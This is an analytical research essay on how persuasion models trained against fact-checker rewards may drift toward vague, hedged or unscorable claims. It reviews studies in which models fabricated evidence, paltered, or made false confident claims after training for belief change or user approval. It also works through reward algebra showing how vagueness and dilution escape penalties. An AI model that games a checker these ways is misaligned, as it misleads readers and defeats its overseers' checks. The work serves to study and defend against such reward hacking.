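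A newsroom can reasonably skip claims it can't verify, because it can check only a small fraction of what politicians say and doesn't endorse the rest by ignoring it. Skipping them makes less sense in a training reward, because a persuader can learn from thousands of attempts that certain kinds of sentence are never penalised. An auditor can use the newsroom's test of verifiability, but has to count the claims that fail it.

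PolitiFact's questions cover two things that a checker like VeriScore does not. A statement can be "rooted in" a verifiable fact without being verifiable as a whole, so a journalist could investigate who would pay the supposed tax on the poor. The journalists also ask whether a statement leaves a misleading impression, whereas VeriScore rates claims one by one and does not assess the impression they leave together.

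### Hard cases

**A sourceless statistic that search can confirm.** "Buses in the centre averaged 7 miles an hour last year" gives no source, but a search may turn up transport authority figures that confirm it. The claim is then scorable and true, and the auditor can separately note the missing source as a fault in the writing. The decision is harder when the number appears on several campaign websites and none explains where it came from. A checker that reads several of these sites could mistake them for independent confirmations. The auditor should trace the number back to a measurement and, if there isn't one, code it as a statistic without a source.

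**A prediction backed by a published model.** "Traffic will fall by 15% by 2030, according to the city's own model" claims both that the model forecasts a 15% fall, which a checker can confirm by reading the city's report, and that traffic will fall by 15%, which is a prediction. If the checker rates only the first claim, the persuader gets credit for an accurate citation while the reader comes away with a belief about 2030 that the checker didn't rate. This is still much better than a bare forecast, because the reader can examine the model's assumptions. The auditor should code the second claim as a prediction with a stated basis, and check that the message hasn't dropped the model's conditions or presented the top of its range as the expected result.

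**"Up to 40%".** "Lower limits cut injuries by up to 40%" is true if injuries fell by 40% in one town and by 2% in fifty others. The claim is general rather than vague because it sets a definite ceiling, and a checker that finds the one town will probably rate it as supported. The auditor should code it as scorable and true, even if many readers will take 40% to be typical. It may still be paltering, which a test of scorability can't detect. If the sentence refers only to "some places" and no search can find them, it is an unattributed generality despite the number.

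**A hedge around a precise number.** Suppose injuries fell by 8% after a new limit took effect, but the cause is uncertain. "The new limit may have cut injuries by 8%" is then an honest claim, but changing the figure to 40% would make the number false, even with the same hedge. An auditor can distinguish these cases by removing the hedge and checking the bare claim. If the claim is well supported, the hedge is unnecessary but harmless. If the evidence is mixed, the hedge is appropriate. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the auditor should code it as false and hedged, whatever verdict the checker gave the full sentence. Auditors should not delete every hedge before scoring, because that would penalise a persuader for appropriate caution.

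### Weasel words and machine bullshit

"Weasel words" is an older term for some of these claims. On Wikipedia they mostly take one of three forms: numerically vague expressions such as "many" or "experts", passives that hide an authority ("it is said"), and adverbs that weaken a claim, such as "probably". An auditor can easily search for these words. But "probably" is often the right word, and a search would miss the forecast that "our air will be among the cleanest in the country", which contains none of these expressions.

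Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present a more recent scheme in *Machine Bullshit*, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. They had OpenAI's o3-mini judge whether a model's response contained any of four kinds of bullshit. All four became more common in their experiments after training on human feedback.

| Category | What the judge looks for | Place among the six types |
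|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Statements that seem meaningful or persuasive but lack substance | Evaluative claim or unattributed generality, if it asserts anything at all |
| Weasel words | Vague or evasive language, including "some", "might" and "experts believe" | Unattributed generality, or a hedge on any type of claim |
| Unverified claim | Confident assertions without sufficient evidence | Statistic without a source or private fact, but often a scorable claim |
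| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omitting context | None, because the statements are scorable and true |

The name "unverified claim" can mislead, because such a claim may still be verifiable. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping assistant tells a customer that all three microwaves have a quick-start button, although its product data doesn't specify this for one of them. The assistant has no basis for the claim, but anyone with that microwave in front of them could check it, and a checker with the right product page could score it. The scheme also has no separate category for predictions or counterfactuals, so an auditor using it alone couldn't tell whether a persuader had moved from invented statistics to forecasts.

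The judge also labels whole responses, so a response with one weasel phrase gets the same label as a response with ten. This makes the scheme unsuitable for calculating a scorable share.

Liang and colleagues tested how well people agree on the four categories and found little agreement, which is a reason for caution about any similar scheme. They asked 1,200 online participants about 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each combination of scenario and category. Agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering, and 0.03 for weasel words.

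The judge matched the majority of participants on 90% of the responses for unverified claims and 83% for weasel words. The second figure is close to what chance would produce, because one answer was much more common than the other. The paper reports a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.21, which implies that chance alone would have produced a match on about 24 of the 30 responses, compared with the judge's 25. The judge matched the majority every time at least 80% of participants agreed, which suggests that it is reliable on clear cases.

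The low agreement may partly reflect the task. Each participant saw only one scenario, so nobody got any practice, and they judged entire responses rather than single assertions. Trained auditors who code one assertion at a time should agree more often, but they ought to check this by coding the same sample independently. They also shouldn't see a model's labels first. When another 300 participants read the judge's reasoning before responding, they agreed with the judge 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the category. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

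### A decision procedure

1. Split the message into assertions. Leave out greetings, requests and questions, unless they take a claim for granted, as in "Why does the council ignore its own residents?"
2. If a sentence reports a claim and also invites the reader to believe it ("experts agree that...", "a model shows that..."), list the report and the claim separately.
3. Remove expressions of weakened commitment, such as "may" and "I suppose", and make a note of them. Keep "roughly" and "up to", which are part of the claim.
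4. Ask which facts would make the claim true. If informed people would disagree because they weigh criteria differently, code it as evaluative. If they would disagree because it leaves open who, where or how much, and the facts fall in the disputed range, code it as an unattributed generality.
5. If the claim is clear enough, look for evidence. If available evidence settles it, code it as true or false, whether or not the message gave a source.
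6. If nothing settles it, find out why. Code it as a prediction if the event is still to come, a counterfactual if the event never took place, a private fact if the evidence is out of public view, and a statistic without a source if nobody can trace the number. Code anything else as "other unverifiable".
7. For each claim that remains unsettled, note whether it has a reasonable basis, such as a published model. For each hedge, note whether it matches the strength of the evidence.
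8. Compare these codes with the checker's output. If the checker dropped a claim or couldn't rate it, mark it as unscorable for that checker, even if the auditor was able to settle it.

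## When a vague claim earns more reward than a precise one

Suppose the persuader arguing for the congestion charge adds a sentence about public support. It could write "Two thirds of residents support the charge", which may be wrong, or "People are coming round to the idea", which the checker will drop. The vague sentence is probably less persuasive, but it can't lower the score.

Simple algebra shows when a vague sentence earns more reward than a precise one. Suppose the precise sentence adds v points of belief change and the vague one adds w, so the persuader loses v − w points by being vague. Let p be the probability that the checker rates the precise sentence as supported. Let T be the number of scored claims already in the message, and a the share of them that the checker rates as supported.

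### When the reward is precision

Suppose the reward is persuasion plus λ times precision, and the checker drops whatever it can't rate. Before the new sentence, aT of the T claims are supported. Adding the precise sentence makes the expected precision

(aT + p) / (T + 1)

which differs from a by (p − a) / (T + 1). Adding the vague sentence leaves precision at a. The vague sentence therefore earns more if

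λ(a − p) / (T + 1) > v − w

For example, let T = 9, a = 0.9 and p = 0.6. The precise sentence lowers expected precision from 0.90 to 0.87. If λ is 10, going from no precision to perfect precision is worth ten points of belief change, so this drop costs 0.3 points. Vagueness pays if it gives up less persuasion than that. (One more checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points in the UK experiments described earlier, so a claim of that value would be about break-even against a vague sentence that persuaded nobody.)

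Adding a claim that is probably true can still lower a message's expected precision if the claim is less reliable than the rest of the message. A claim with a 60% chance of being true raises expected precision when the other claims are 50% accurate, but if all the other claims are true, adding any claim that isn't certain lowers it. The incentive to be vague therefore gets stronger as the persuader becomes more accurate.

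Making one claim vague can also make it worthwhile to do the same to the next. Suppose a persuader has five claims with a 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being rated as supported, and loses 0.3 points of persuasion for each one it makes vague. If none is vague, the expected precision is 0.79. Making the 60% claim vague raises this to about 0.84, which adds 0.48 points at λ = 10. The 70% claim is now the weakest, and making it vague adds another 0.46 points. Doing the same to the 80% claim adds 0.42. The process stops at the 90% claim, where the gain would be only 0.25, less than the 0.3 points lost. By then three of the five claims are vague, including one that had an 80% chance of being rated as supported.

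Each claim affects the reward less in a long message. With the same values of a and p, the precise sentence would lower the reward by 1.5 points if the message had one scored claim instead of nine, and by 0.12 if it had 24. A persuader can therefore dilute a doubtful claim with safe ones instead of making it vague.

The result is different under the F1 score at K. As long as the message has fewer than K supported claims, adding a precise claim raises the expected score whenever p is greater than half the current F1, a threshold that never exceeds 50%. With K at 20, the example message scores 0.56, and adding the 60% claim raises the expected score to 0.58. With K at 5, the same claim lowers the expected score because the message already gets full marks for quantity.

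In these formulas, p is the probability that the checker supports the claim, which may be well below the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a persuader is 95% sure of a fact about a local bus route, but the checker's search confirms only 70% of true facts that obscure. Then p is about 0.67, and in a message at 90% precision the persuader has an incentive to make the fact vague even though it is almost certainly true.

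### A fixed penalty for each false claim

A developer could instead subtract c points for each claim that the checker rates false. The precise sentence then earns v − c(1 − p) on average, with p now the chance that the checker doesn't rate it false, and the vague one earns w. Vagueness pays if

c(1 − p) > v − w

If p is 0.6 and c is 1, the vague sentence earns more reward when it loses less than 0.4 points of persuasion. Neither a nor T appears in this condition, so surrounding a doubtful claim with safe ones doesn't help. The penalty never favours precision, because a vague claim has no expected penalty, while a precise claim has one unless it is certain to pass.

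The condition changes if the developer also adds b points for each supported claim. If the checker rates every scored claim as either supported or false, the vague sentence earns more reward when c(1 − p) − bp > v − w. With b and c both at 1, the 60% claim gains 0.2 points on average from the checker, so the vague sentence earns more only if its score for persuasiveness is more than 0.2 points higher than the precise one's.

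### When unscorable claims count as unsupported

Suppose the reward is precision again, but the checker counts any claim it can't rate as unsupported. The vague sentence then lowers precision from 0.90 to 0.81, while the precise one lowers it only to 0.87. For any value of a, the precise sentence has the higher expected precision, by p / (T + 1). The vague sentence can earn more reward only if it is more persuasive, by over 0.6 points in this example.

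However, not mentioning public support keeps precision at 0.90, so the persuader does better to say nothing about it unless the precise sentence adds more than 0.3 points of persuasion. This policy can therefore produce shorter messages with fewer uncertain claims of any kind.

Many real checkers fall between the two policies, because the extractor drops some vague claims and sends others to the search step, where nothing confirms them. If it drops a share d of them, the condition for vagueness to pay is

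λ(da − p) / (T + 1) > v − w

In the example, da is greater than p only if the checker drops more than two thirds of vague claims. Otherwise, a vague claim has no accuracy advantage over a claim with a 60% chance of passing.

| Reward | Vagueness pays if | In the example, v − w must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, drops vague claims | λ(a − p) / (T + 1) > v − w | 0.3 |
| Precision, drops 80% of them | λ(0.8a − p) / (T + 1) > v − w | 0.12 |
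| Precision, counts them as unsupported | −λp / (T + 1) > v − w | −0.6 |
| Fixed penalty c = 1 per false claim | c(1 − p) > v − w | 0.4 |

### What the formulas leave out

The persuader could also find the real poll and write that 48% of residents support the charge. If the checker is certain to confirm this, precision rises from 0.90 to 0.91, which is worth 0.1 points at λ = 10. So a persuader that knows the true figure still earns more by being vague if the vague sentence is more persuasive by over 0.1 points. That seems likely here, since telling readers that most residents don't support the charge may not help the case for it.

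The formulas also assume that a precise claim is equally persuasive whether it is true or false, which is roughly what the experiments with human debaters suggested. In those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that claim density predicted which human persuaders did better. But they counted only checkable claims, so the result gives some indication of v but none of w.

Treating each sentence separately is a bigger simplification. "People are coming round to the idea" may be more convincing after four precise facts than on its own, because readers assume the writer has evidence for it too. But a reader who expects a campaigner to use the best evidence available may take a vague sentence as a sign that there isn't any, which would make w negative.

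Finally, v and w are whatever the training setup measures. If a second model plays the reader, and vague appeals persuade that model more than they persuade people, training will reward vagueness in a way that it wouldn't with a human audience.

### Whether training finds the vague version

Training can reward vague claims only if the persuader sometimes produces them. Suppose training compares eight drafts per prompt. If the persuader makes a given claim vague in one draft out of 100, about 8% of prompts will have a vague version to reward. If it does so in one out of 10,000, fewer than 0.1% will.

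Vague claims already seem to be common when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 try to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories, then used other language models to extract and classify its claims. Under the ordinary prompt, 15% of the extracted claims, or about four per conversation, were too broad, hedged or underspecified to verify as written. With the newer GPT-5.2, the share was 19%, or about eight per conversation. These are probably undercounts, because the extraction prompt excluded opinions and general rhetoric.

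The difference in reward must also be large enough to stand out from noise. Suppose a vague draft earns 0.2 points more than a precise one on average, but rewards vary between drafts with a standard deviation of 3 points for other reasons. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after around 1,800 drafts of each kind. A long training run can average over many thousands of drafts.

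The persuader also doesn't need an estimate of p for each claim. If its statistics fail fact-checking more often than its generalities, training can make it write fewer statistics overall, including accurate ones.

### How much persuasion depends on facts

The remaining unknown is v − w. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade without facts.

In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,290 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 restated the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 argued against the theory with reasons and evidence, and average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6. Under the "No Facts" prompt, GPT-4 still had to persuade participants and make clear that it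 thought the theory was false, but it could not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or reasoned argument. Average confidence fell by 3.8 points. After adjusting for initial confidence, the difference between the two conditions was 7.2 points (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4).

Even the 3.8 points may overstate the effect of the fact-free messages. In a second experiment, people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. If we subtract that from both conditions, GPT-4 kept about a quarter of its effect without facts, rather than a third. The comparison is rough because the second experiment used different participants and a newer model.

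Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found something similar in two elections. In Canada and Poland, AI models argued for one of two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between them from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in final preference between participants whose model supported one candidate and those whose model supported the other. When the models argued without facts, the effect fell by 5.9 points in Canada (95% interval 2.5 to 9.3) and 7.7 points in Poland (3.7 to 11.8).

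| Experiment | Effect with facts | Effect without facts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, US (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 | 3.8 | 35% |
| Candidate preference, Canada (Lin and colleagues) | 10.0 | 4.2 | 41% |
| Candidate preference, Poland (Lin and colleagues) | 9.9 | 2.2 | 22% |

The fact-free messages may have backfired with one group in Poland. When a model argued for Karol Nawrocki without facts, his supporters moved 3.3 points toward his opponent. However, that figure compares ratings before and after the conversation, with no control group. People who first give a rating near one end of a scale tend to give one closer to the middle the second time, so the model may not have caused the change.

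These results suggest that a persuader would be much less effective if it gave up all its facts, but giving up only some may matter much less. Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4 to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. The number of specific empirical claims fell from 12.5 to 7.9 per conversation, but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than under the ordinary prompt. The difference could easily be due to chance. Even at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, the brief version was only 1.5 points less effective, or about 0.3 points for each specific claim it left out. Brevity also changed other things, including how much the model tried to build rapport, so this isn't a clean estimate of how much one claim adds. But it fits the idea that the tenth fact adds less than the first, in which case a persuader could make its most doubtful claims vague and remain almost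 as persuasive.

### Removing facts is different from making them vague

A persuader under a factuality penalty can keep its argument and make only the details vague. The No Facts prompt changed much more, leading GPT-4 to turn to stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of conversations, its first message encouraged empathy, for example by asking the participant to think about the victims of the events. GPT-4 made 7.1 factual claims per conversation, down from 26.2, and only 0.7 of them were specific empirical claims.

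The number of vague claims also fell, from about 4 per conversation under the ordinary prompt to about 1.2. The share of claims that Costello and colleagues classed as general or underspecified rose from 15% to 18%, but there were far fewer claims in total. The extractor may have missed many vague assertions in both conditions, but there is no sign here that GPT-4 replaced each precise claim with a vague one.

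It also almost stopped appealing to expert consensus, which appeared in 63% of first messages under the ordinary prompt and 3% under No Facts. A persuader trained against a checker could keep making these appeals, since "experts increasingly agree" can escape scoring. Giving them up might make it less persuasive. Across the experiment, messages that relied more on sources and experts were associated with larger falls in belief, by 3.2 points per standard deviation, even after accounting for their use of facts and evidence. Costello and colleagues' definition of expert consensus doesn't require a message to name any experts. But the association could also reflect named sources, which a checker can look up, and the researchers didn't randomly assign how much each message cited experts.

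Lin and colleagues' prompt is closer to a test of vagueness. They told the model to "keep it general" and avoid specific facts about the candidates, though they also banned reasoned argument. One resulting message compares Mark Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and a skilled gardener, and mentions his "proven track record" without giving any details of it. Another praises Pierre Poilievre for laying the foundation of a strong economy. A checker would probably drop most of this, but messages of this kind kept 41% of the effect in Canada.

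The Polish experiment also tested a "non-specific" prompt, which left out the advice on how to persuade. Despite its name, it didn't ask for vaguer claims, so it can't be used to estimate w. Its effect was 1.8 points smaller than the ordinary prompt's, which could be chance.

These experiments probably underestimate how persuasive vague messages could become. The models were instructed to follow a restriction but had not been trained to persuade within it. In a training run, the persuader would try many vague versions of a claim and keep those that shifted readers' views most.

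A rough estimate of v − w is still possible. If the whole 7.2-point loss under No Facts came from having 11.8 fewer specific claims per conversation, each claim added about 0.6 points. In the earlier example, the vague claim would then earn more reward than the precise one once λ exceeded about 20. At λ = 20, a drop in precision from 100% to 90% lowers the reward as much as losing two points of belief change. The incentive to make doubtful claims vague could therefore appear at ordinary settings, even if the vague version is no more persuasive than fact-free text.

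### Hedged claims

The evidence on whether hedging reduces persuasion is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on what the writer hedges and how.

Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008), in *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, distinguish statements of data from interpretations of data. They argue that hedges on data can hinder persuasion, as can colloquial hedges on interpretations. The result for data matters most here because a factuality penalty applies to data statements such as "injuries fell by 40%". Changing this to "injuries may have fallen by 40%" could avoid the penalty but might make the text less persuasive.

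Advertising studies differ on whether hedging makes a claim less persuasive. Verhoest and Verbrugge (2016) showed 211 participants advertising claims with hedges ("probably"), pledges ("undoubtedly") or numbers ("90% satisfied customers"). The hedged claims were less persuasive than the other two kinds and made people less willing to buy. But *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) describes earlier experiments, including one that used texts for four products, in which hedges and pledges were equally persuasive.

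Part of the disagreement may come from treating all hedges alike. *The Persuasive Impact of Different Types of Hedges* (Oba, Berger and Boghrati, 2024) found, using online reviews and laboratory experiments, that hedges were more persuasive when they implied a higher likelihood or expressed a personal view rather than a general one, because they made the writer seem more confident. If so, "I think the charge will probably work" should lose less persuasiveness than "it's possible that charges work". Both are hard for a checker to score, so a persuader could learn to use the first kind and avoid most of that loss.

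*Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) found that hedging had contrasting effects on objective and subjective measures of argument quality. A developer who uses a model's judgement of quality as a proxy for persuasion could therefore reward hedges that don't help persuade readers, or penalise ones that do. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that expressing uncertainty made information spread less in that setting. That matters to a campaign that wants people to share its messages, but a reward based on one reader's change of belief wouldn't include it.

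### Claims that nobody can test

Some psychologists have argued that a belief can be more attractive when it is impossible to disprove. In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) found that religious participants held their beliefs with more conviction when they saw them as untestable. When facts threatened their views, participants also gave more untestable reasons for them. These findings are about people defending what they already believe, so they suggest that unfalsifiable claims could work well on supporters, but not that they would win over someone who disagrees.

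In *It Could Have Been True*, Effron (2018) found that people judged a false statement less unethical to tell after considering how it might have been true in different circumstances, especially if it suited their politics. Helgason and Effron (2022), in *It Might Become True*, found a similar effect when people imagined how a falsehood could become true in the future. Research on counterfactuals and predictions has mostly not measured persuasion, however, and participants in these studies could excuse a statement that they still knew was false. The results therefore don't show how far "had we acted ten years ago, many children would have been spared asthma" would change a reader's mind. But they suggest that readers may be lenient toward a persuader that moves from false claims about the present to claims about what might have been or might still be.

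To measure v − w directly, an experiment would have to replace randomly chosen precise claims in a message with vague versions and keep everything else fixed, including length. Costello and colleagues recommend a related experiment that would separately vary the amount, selection, specificity and sourcing of evidence. For a factuality reward, it would help to test each type of unscorable claim separately, because forecasts, hedges and appeals to unnamed experts may differ greatly in how much of a message's persuasiveness they preserve.

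## What trained models have done so far

No published experiment seems to have directly measured drift toward claims that a fact-checker can't score. Such an experiment would train a persuader on both belief change and a fact-checker's score, then compare the share of these claims before and after training. Persuasion training tends to reward mainly belief change. For instance, *ToMAP* (2025) scores a persuader by how far it moves a simulated reader's agreement, and adds auxiliary rewards for format and writing quality.

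The closest experiments each cover only part of training a persuasive model against a fact-checker. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained persuaders and penalised them for inventing evidence, but counted only specific inventions. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, trained a model on VeriScore's verdicts, and Amatya and colleagues repeated that training along with four similar methods, but all of these models answered questions rather than writing persuasive text. Liang and colleagues studied assistants trained to please their users, without a fact-checker. None of these studies counted claims that could not be scored.

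### Persuaders with no fact-checker

Wei and colleagues built a courtroom game from 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The persuader plays the prosecutor and has three rounds to convince a second model, the juror, that the defendant is guilty. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could treat any specific fact missing from it as a fabrication. After each round, the juror reports a probability of guilt. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

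The persuaders were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They were rewarded for raising the juror's probability over the game, with a small bonus for correct formatting. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning against the stubborn juror, the average rise increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims increased from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game contained at least one fabricated claim after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one. The fabrication also carried over to two other settings, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

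The invented evidence was very precise. In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. Although its prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented, the trained Qwen3-4B invented a handwritten confession, which it quoted to the juror, and surveillance video from a public house, which it timed to the minute.

This result matches the earlier algebra for the case where nothing penalises false claims and precise claims persuade better than vague ones. But the game's design also favours this result. According to the juror's prompt, any evidence the prosecutor reveals is true, so the juror has little reason to doubt a surveillance video in a Victorian trial. The stubborn juror is also told to heavily discount weak, vague or merely rhetorical arguments. Fabrication was therefore more effective than it would be with a suspicious human reader, and vagueness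 was probably less effective.

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. False information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final probability of guilt. Logical argument was also associated with a higher probability, and the reward didn't distinguish it from the other two.

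### Assistants that learned to please

Liang and colleagues found a similar move from caution to confident claims in models fine-tuned on human feedback for immediate user satisfaction. In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The researchers varied whether the assistant's data showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this unknown.

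| What the data showed | What Llama-3-8B told the customer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | Not known | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Nothing either way | The product has the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | The product has the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In this shop, training for approval nearly eliminated honest "I don't know" answers, which are almost impossible to fact-check, and pushed the model toward definite claims that the customer wanted to hear. So pressure to please doesn't by itself push a model toward claims that nobody can check.

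Vaguer language became more common too. In the shop, responses with weasel words increased by 26.8%, compared with 39.8% for empty rhetoric, 55.6% for unverified claims and 57.8% for paltering. On a set of political questions, however, weasel words increased most, by 9.8%, while paltering and unverified claims increased by only about 4% each. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that a model can bluff more easily about whether a camera has a certain lens than about a contested policy. These figures are all rough because people agreed little about which responses fitted any of the four labels.

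Unlike these assistants, a persuader has a side to argue for. Liang and colleagues have some evidence on how having a side affects responses, from models they prompted but didn't train. When they put a left- or right-leaning prefix before political questions, the share of Llama-3.3-70B's responses with empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36%, and the share with paltering rose from 0% to 19%.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of language harmed customers by regressing the value customers got from their purchase on the four labels. After training, weasel words had no detectable effect. Unverified claims reduced that value by about half a point on the paper's scale, much as before, but the harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89, making it the most harmful of the four. A fact-checker with access to the product data could have penalised many of the false claims in this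 shop, but it would not have penalised the paltering, which consists of true statements.

### Penalising a persuader for fabrication

Wei and colleagues next added a penalty to the courtroom game. A model reads the prosecutor's arguments and checks them for eleven forbidden strategies. Four are distortive: inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, making false promises, and presenting rumour as fact. Seven are coercive, such as dictating what probability the juror should believe or misstating the burden of proof. The reward becomes

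R = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1·f − 0.3·n

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probability of guilt at the start and end, f is the formatting score, and n is the number of forbidden strategies that appear at least once in the game.

A penalty of 0.3 is large here, because using three forbidden strategies cancels out the biggest rise a persuader could get from the stubborn juror. However, the penalty applies to each strategy, not to each false claim. A persuader that cuts its fabrications from six to one receives the same penalty and may be less persuasive, so its reward improves only if it stops inventing evidence altogether. Under the fixed penalty per false claim in the previous section, removing any false claim would reduce the penalty.

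Training lasted 200 steps, and the prompt listed the permitted and forbidden strategies. In some runs, the persuader was first trained on 614 clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

| Starting point | Model | Forbidden strategies per game | Juror's change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| No examples | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
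| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty worked, but it reduced the gain in persuasion. Without it, and with a plainer prompt, the juror's change of belief had grown by roughly 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. The examples helped with both goals, presumably because they gave the persuader legitimate arguments that it would rarely have produced by itself, whereas a penalty can only discourage false ones.

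Most of the improvement came from removing coercive strategies. A persuader can delete "I urge you to update your belief" and keep its argument, but if it deletes a forged confession, it loses the argument. The all-or-nothing penalty for fabrication may also have made distortive strategies harder to remove.

Wei and colleagues report only a total for the four distortions, so it is unclear which ones remained under the penalty. Inventing and misrepresenting evidence are among the six most used strategies in the study, while false promises and rumours are not, so those that remained are probably a mixture of the first two. If they are mostly invention, the penalty was too weak or too blunt. If they are mostly misrepresentation, the persuader may have moved from making up evidence to misrepresenting the evidence it had, which is closer to the kind of substitution that a factuality reward might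 cause.

Two gentler remedies did much less. Listing the forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced their use at first, but they quickly returned once training rewarded belief change alone. In one game, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then cited a letter that doesn't appear in the evidence. The researchers also trained the persuaders to tell fabricated evidence from real evidence. Their accuracy became nearly perfect, yet they used about as many forbidden strategies as before, so knowing that a claim is false evidently doesn't stop a model from making it when the reward still favours it. Separate probes suggest that confusion was also part of the problem, because the models hadn't always recognised their own fabrications.

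### What the courtroom auditor left out

The drop in forbidden strategies doesn't show what replaced them. The auditor that looks for false information counts only invented facts that are specific and checkable, such as a named person, an object, a document, a date or a number. It is instructed to put all other claims that go beyond the evidence in a second list, "other_unsupported". These include characterisations ("suspicious"), statements about what is missing ("there is no alibi") and conclusions drawn from real evidence, however unjustified. Doubtful cases also go in the second list.

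These rules make sense for counting fabrications, because a prosecutor who calls a story implausible hasn't fabricated anything. But when the count is used as a penalty, the persuader can avoid it by changing "a note in Gutteridge's handwriting confesses to the theft" to "his conduct is that of a guilty man", which removes the false claim but adds one that the auditor is instructed not to count. The separate check for misrepresentation also exempts general expressions of certainty, such as calling the evidence overwhelming. Appeals to experts and to majority opinion are also permitted.

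Wei and colleagues print part of a game played after the penalty training, on the same theft case. The note and the video no longer appear. The prosecutor mostly repeats the listed evidence and interprets it: the defendants' denials are "highly incriminating", and a remark made on arrest is "not the language of a mistake". The juror's probability of guilt still rises from 10% to 35% after the first round and 82% after the second. Neither version mentions that one defendant's wife testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself, and none of the eleven strategies covers leaving out evidence.

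This version is much better than one with a forged confession, and a human prosecutor might argue the same way. But Wei and colleagues chose this single game to illustrate the improvement, so it can't show whether interpretation increased as fabrication fell. The data to find out may already exist, because the auditor produced the second list for each game it checked, but they report only the number of fabrications. Comparing the length of the second list before and after the penalty would come close to measuring drift.

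The improvement may also be smaller than measured, because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror, decided the penalties during training and measured the strategies afterwards. A persuader could have learned which wordings this model fails to flag, and the final audit would miss them too. The trade-offs were similar with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this tests whether the arguments persuade another reader, not whether another auditor would find fewer distortions.

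Human annotators partly addressed this problem by reviewing the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some from persuaders halfway through penalty training. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.81), but they saw the verdicts before judging, which tends to raise agreement. They also judged the same eleven strategies as the auditor, so the check did not cover claims outside that list.

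### Training on a checker's score

Chen and colleagues come closer to a real factuality reward, since their checker extracts claims and searches the web for evidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions, using the reward described earlier:

R = S / (T + 1) + a·log(1 + S) + b·Q

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues trained versions with different weights on these terms and compared them on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

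| Reward | a | b | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
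| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. According to the checker, adding the detail term to precision increased both the number and the share of supported claims. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had inflated both numbers with correct but more general statements that were less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about his work were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

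These statements are general rather than vague, in the sense used earlier, because a checker can rate them. The model therefore hadn't drifted, but it had learned another way to score well while telling the reader less, which claim-level accuracy can't detect. The relevance term mostly fixed this. With a weight of only 0.1, it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points.

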